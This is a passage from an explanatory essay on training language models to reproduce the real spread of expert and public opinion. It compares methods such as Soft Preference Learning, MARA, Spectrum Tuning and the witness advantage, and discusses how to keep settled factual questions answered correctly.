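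The comparison depends on how silent participants are counted. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and only 24.0% of all 100 human groups agreed if their last recorded answers count. Using that figure would have made the models' excess agreement look much larger. Shao chose the comparison with the 45 groups after seeing the data, but a second comparison, based on the answers people actually submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

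Much of the agreement came from the models' own reasoning rather than persuasion. When Shao hid the other members' messages, full agreement among the models that reasoned first fell only from 100% to 91%, because they had arrived at the same answer separately. Among the models that answered directly, it fell from 87% to 31%, so those models were responding strongly to each other. Giving each model a different starting opinion did not preserve the differences for long. The models that reasoned first kept their assigned answer only 17% of the time, and the others 35%.

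Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" to keep the models from relying on the familiar solution. The groups that reasoned first still agreed 98.7% of the time, but the share that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%.

The experiment used two settings of one DeepSeek model, with a smaller check on a Qwen model that also agreed too often. A logic puzzle has a correct answer that makes the models more likely to agree, but the newborn case has no such answer. Shao reports that simulated groups agreed too little on a subjective task. A simulated ethics committee could therefore agree too much or too little, and a hospital would have to compare it with real committees before relying on it.

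### Separating variety from the reference model

Remedies that change the model itself cost more, but they can alter the probabilities that prompts and temperature only work around. Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, splits preference tuning's usual penalty into two parts with separate weights, one for variety ($\alpha$) and one for similarity to the reference model ($\beta$). It maximises

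$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's answers. If a share $p$ of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds at the optimum are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Ordinary preference tuning is the special case in which $\alpha = \beta$. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and the reference model gives A 90% of the time:

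| Setting | How often the tuned model gives A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning, α = β = 0.1 | 99.8% |
| Ordinary tuning, α = β = 1 | 93% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 65% |

A developer with a single weight can stop exaggerating the raters' majority only by accepting the reference model's preference in full. Adding a second weight allows the developer to reduce both effects and come close to the raters' 60%.

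The method acts like a temperature for whole replies, flattening their probabilities but keeping their order, so the best reply is still the most likely. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it increased variety with less loss of quality than raising the ordinary temperature. But quality still fell when $\alpha$ was large, and the best results came from settings between ordinary tuning and $\alpha = 1$. Developers who want good general performance may therefore have to stop short of the setting that matches the raters. And because the raters may not be experts, even a perfect match to them may not reproduce expert disagreement.

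### Giving all good answers equal weight

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good reply. Among the good replies in a batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called $z$, and gives each good reply $y$ the reward

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

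Rarer good replies get a bonus that exactly offsets their lower probability under the reference model. Replies below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the earlier mathematics example, the model used algebra 30% of the time and a diagram 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the diagram solution gets a bonus of $0.1 \times \ln 1.5 \approx 0.04$, which makes the two solutions equally likely at the optimum.

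GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to answer either "1" or "2", with both answers counting as correct. Under ordinary training, the model settled on a single answer in all but one run. With a training method called MARA, it gave both answers about equally often in many runs and still followed the required format. On creative requests, MARA beat two standard training methods on a separate quality score and on most measures of variety. The replies were still less varied in meaning than those of the model before training.

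For the newborn case, MARA would train the model towards a 50–50 split, which is close to the panel's 56–44 split only by coincidence. A developer could target the panel's shares by adding $\beta \ln q(y)$ to the reward, where $q(y)$ is the panel's share for answer $y$. The formula for the optimum then gives probabilities proportional to $q(y)$, but GX-Chen and colleagues did not test this. Long replies are also a problem because MARA gives equal weight to individual texts. If the model can write twice as many good replies in favour of continuing as against it, that recommendation could get twice the weight. To avoid this, the developer would have to group replies by recommendation first.

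### Training on many people's answers

Preference tuning compares replies, but a model can also learn a distribution by predicting what different people answered. If 14 of 25 physicians say "continue", a model that sees only the question predicts best by giving that answer a probability of 56%. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, rewards this because it is a proper scoring rule.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, ratings and random draws. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by many answers from the same source in random order. The model is trained only to predict the answers. It must predict the first from the description alone, which encourages it to spread its probability over all plausible answers. For later answers, it can use the earlier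 ones to work out whose views or which random process they reflect.

Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets held out of training. The resulting models had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target of 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Most of the gain over the instruction-tuned models therefore comes from keeping the pretrained model's spread. But the pretrained models put only about half their probability on valid answers, and Spectrum Tuning raised this above 90%.

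The method also increased variety on tasks that have many valid answers but no specified shares. In 100 attempts, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma model gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the instruction-tuned version. However, the Spectrum-tuned models did worse than the instruction-tuned ones on general tests, and about as well as the pretrained models. They also often ignored instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need one model for the best single answer and another for a realistic spread, or a way to combine them.

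Simpler training on survey answers can also work. Jo trained the small Llama model on the share of the public that gave each answer, which reduced its average distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on individual survey responses, and with enough data the models' variety came close to the human level in all three surveys. Training on human-written programs also reduced variety in models that had varied too much. But training on pairs of better and worse answers narrowed the simulated philosophers' views, even though the better answers came from real philosophers, so the training objective seems to matter as much as the source of the answers.

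### Rewarding answers that the model gives too rarely

Reinforcement learning can also target named shares, but it usually scores one reply at a time, and no single reply shows whether a distribution is right. Arabi and colleagues solve this with the witness advantage. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward that depends on how often the other attempts gave it:

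$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the answer, $q(x_i)$ is its target share, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other attempts.

Suppose the target is 60–40, and 9 of the other 10 attempts gave the majority answer. If the remaining attempt also gives the majority answer, its reward is $2(0.6 - 0.9) = -0.6$. If it gives the minority answer, its reward is $2(0.4 - 0.1) = +0.6$.

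Suppose ten of the 11 attempts give the majority answer and one gives the minority answer. Each majority answer gets −0.6. The minority answer gets $2(0.4 - 0) = +0.8$, because none of the other ten attempts gave it. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, −0.47, which leaves about −0.13 for each majority answer and +1.27 for the minority answer. It then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. In a simple model whose only adjustable number is the log-odds of the majority answer, the update lowers that number by 0.116 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the probability of the majority answer would fall from 90% to 88.9%.

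When the other attempts already split 60–40, both rewards are zero. Subtracting the average introduces a slight bias towards concentrated answers, but this bias shrinks as the group grows. Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64, for which the bias shifts the final distribution by at most 0.016.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to draw from distributions described in the prompt, then tested it on families of distributions it had not been trained on. The error in the table is the median excess distance relative to a perfect sampler. The other columns show scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

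| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Cross-entropy training on the target shares | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage had the lowest error and almost no side effects, and training took about an hour on one graphics processor. An error of 0.376 is still large, though. Verbalized sampling did badly partly because this small model's verbalized probabilities were also wrong, so it might do better with a larger model.

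Results were better on tasks with at most six options. Training on questions about coloured balls in an urn and on opinion questions from different countries cut the model's error on new questions of the same kinds by 80% to 92%. These prompts stated the target share for each answer, so the test measured whether the model could follow the shares, not whether it knew them. When the model had to infer the shares, for example from the respondent's country, its error still fell by 56% to 69%. The method needs a finite list of answers, so a developer training a model to write medical advice would first have to group the replies by what they recommend.

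### New questions and new populations

A model that matches only the questions it trained on is no more useful than the survey itself. For public opinion, there is fairly good evidence that the match carries over to new questions. In Jo's study (accepted at a 2026 workshop), training on one topic almost always improved the match on others. The improvement was largest between topics that seem related, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions, and from technology to online culture.

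The improvement depends heavily on the model. Wu and colleagues tested an existing method of training on opinion shares, using questions outside the training data. With Mistral 7B, the method had a distance of 0.217, much better than Demographic Pluralism's 0.292. With a Qwen model of similar size, its distance was 0.539, worse than the 0.394 the model achieved with a simple prompt and without the training. A developer therefore has to test the method on each model, using questions that model has not seen.

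Reproducing the spread is harder for new populations. Wu and colleagues also tested Prompts to Proxies, which learns a separate mixture of simulated people for each country, so it can make predictions only for countries that already have survey data. Demographic Pluralism needs population statistics for a new country, but not opinion data. Arabi and colleagues found that training on urns and national opinion reduced the error by 61% to 72% on the book preferences of different demographic groups, a task the model had not trained on, though the prompts for that task also stated the shares.

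None of these experiments tested whether training carries over to a panel of experts. A team working with physicians could test this by keeping whole cases out of the training data, and then a whole specialty. If the model reproduced the spread of answers on new cases, that would show it had learned something general about the physicians in its data. Doing the same for the missing specialty would be stronger evidence that it could represent physicians nobody had surveyed.

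The side effects can also be hard to predict. Jo's training on opinion surveys made the model worse at MMLU, perhaps because both use lettered options. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess the most popular survey answers, improved the model's MMLU scores but made its creative writing worse. It cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. Even the witness advantage lowered MMLU by 2.1 points when Arabi and colleagues trained on opinions and urns. A developer should therefore check abilities that seem unrelated to the training.

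### Keeping settled questions settled

Any remedy that increases the spread of answers equally on all questions will also make a model answer settled questions wrong more often. Suppose 97% of raters prefer the correct answer to a factual question, and the other 3% mistakenly prefer a wrong one. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, Soft Preference Learning at $\alpha = 1$ would produce the wrong answer in 3% of conversations. Ordinary tuning at 0.1 would almost never produce it.

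The safest solution is to set a target for each question. Experts can decide which questions are settled, and the developer can then set a target of 100% for the correct answer to those questions and use the panel's shares as targets for the others. The witness advantage works for both kinds of question. If 9 of the other 10 attempts answered a settled question correctly, another correct answer earns $2(1 - 0.9) = +0.2$ and a wrong one earns $2(0 - 0.1) = -0.2$. MARA offers similar protection as long as its threshold excludes wrong answers. This only works if somebody can tell good answers from bad ones, which experts must also do when they decide whether a question is contested.

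Another option is to widen the model's answers only on request. Prompts for several answers already do this, as does a program that draws from a list of shares. Researchers have recently tried to build this control into the model through training. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a model with special tokens that select different kinds of answer, and *PRISM* (2026) is meant to let users call up variety when they need it. In mathematics and programming, *PRISM* preserved variety during further training. Both methods are designed to produce variety among good answers, so a developer would still need to set the shares separately to match a panel.

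If a model can reproduce the spread on request, someone or something still has to decide when it should. If a system mistakes 5% of settled questions for contested ones and then samples from an 80–20 split between the right answer and a wrong one, 1% of its answers to settled questions will be wrong. In a simulated survey, the researcher can avoid this by marking the contested questions in advance. When giving advice, the system can describe the disagreement instead of sampling from it. Mistaking a settled question for a contested one then creates false balance, but the reader can at least see both answers.

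Before releasing a retrained model, a developer should therefore run two tests, both with the temperature and prompts that users will get. One measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the panel's on contested questions, and the other counts wrong answers on settled ones. Averaging the results could hide that the model had become better at representing physicians' views on the newborn but worse at telling people that antibiotics don't cure colds.
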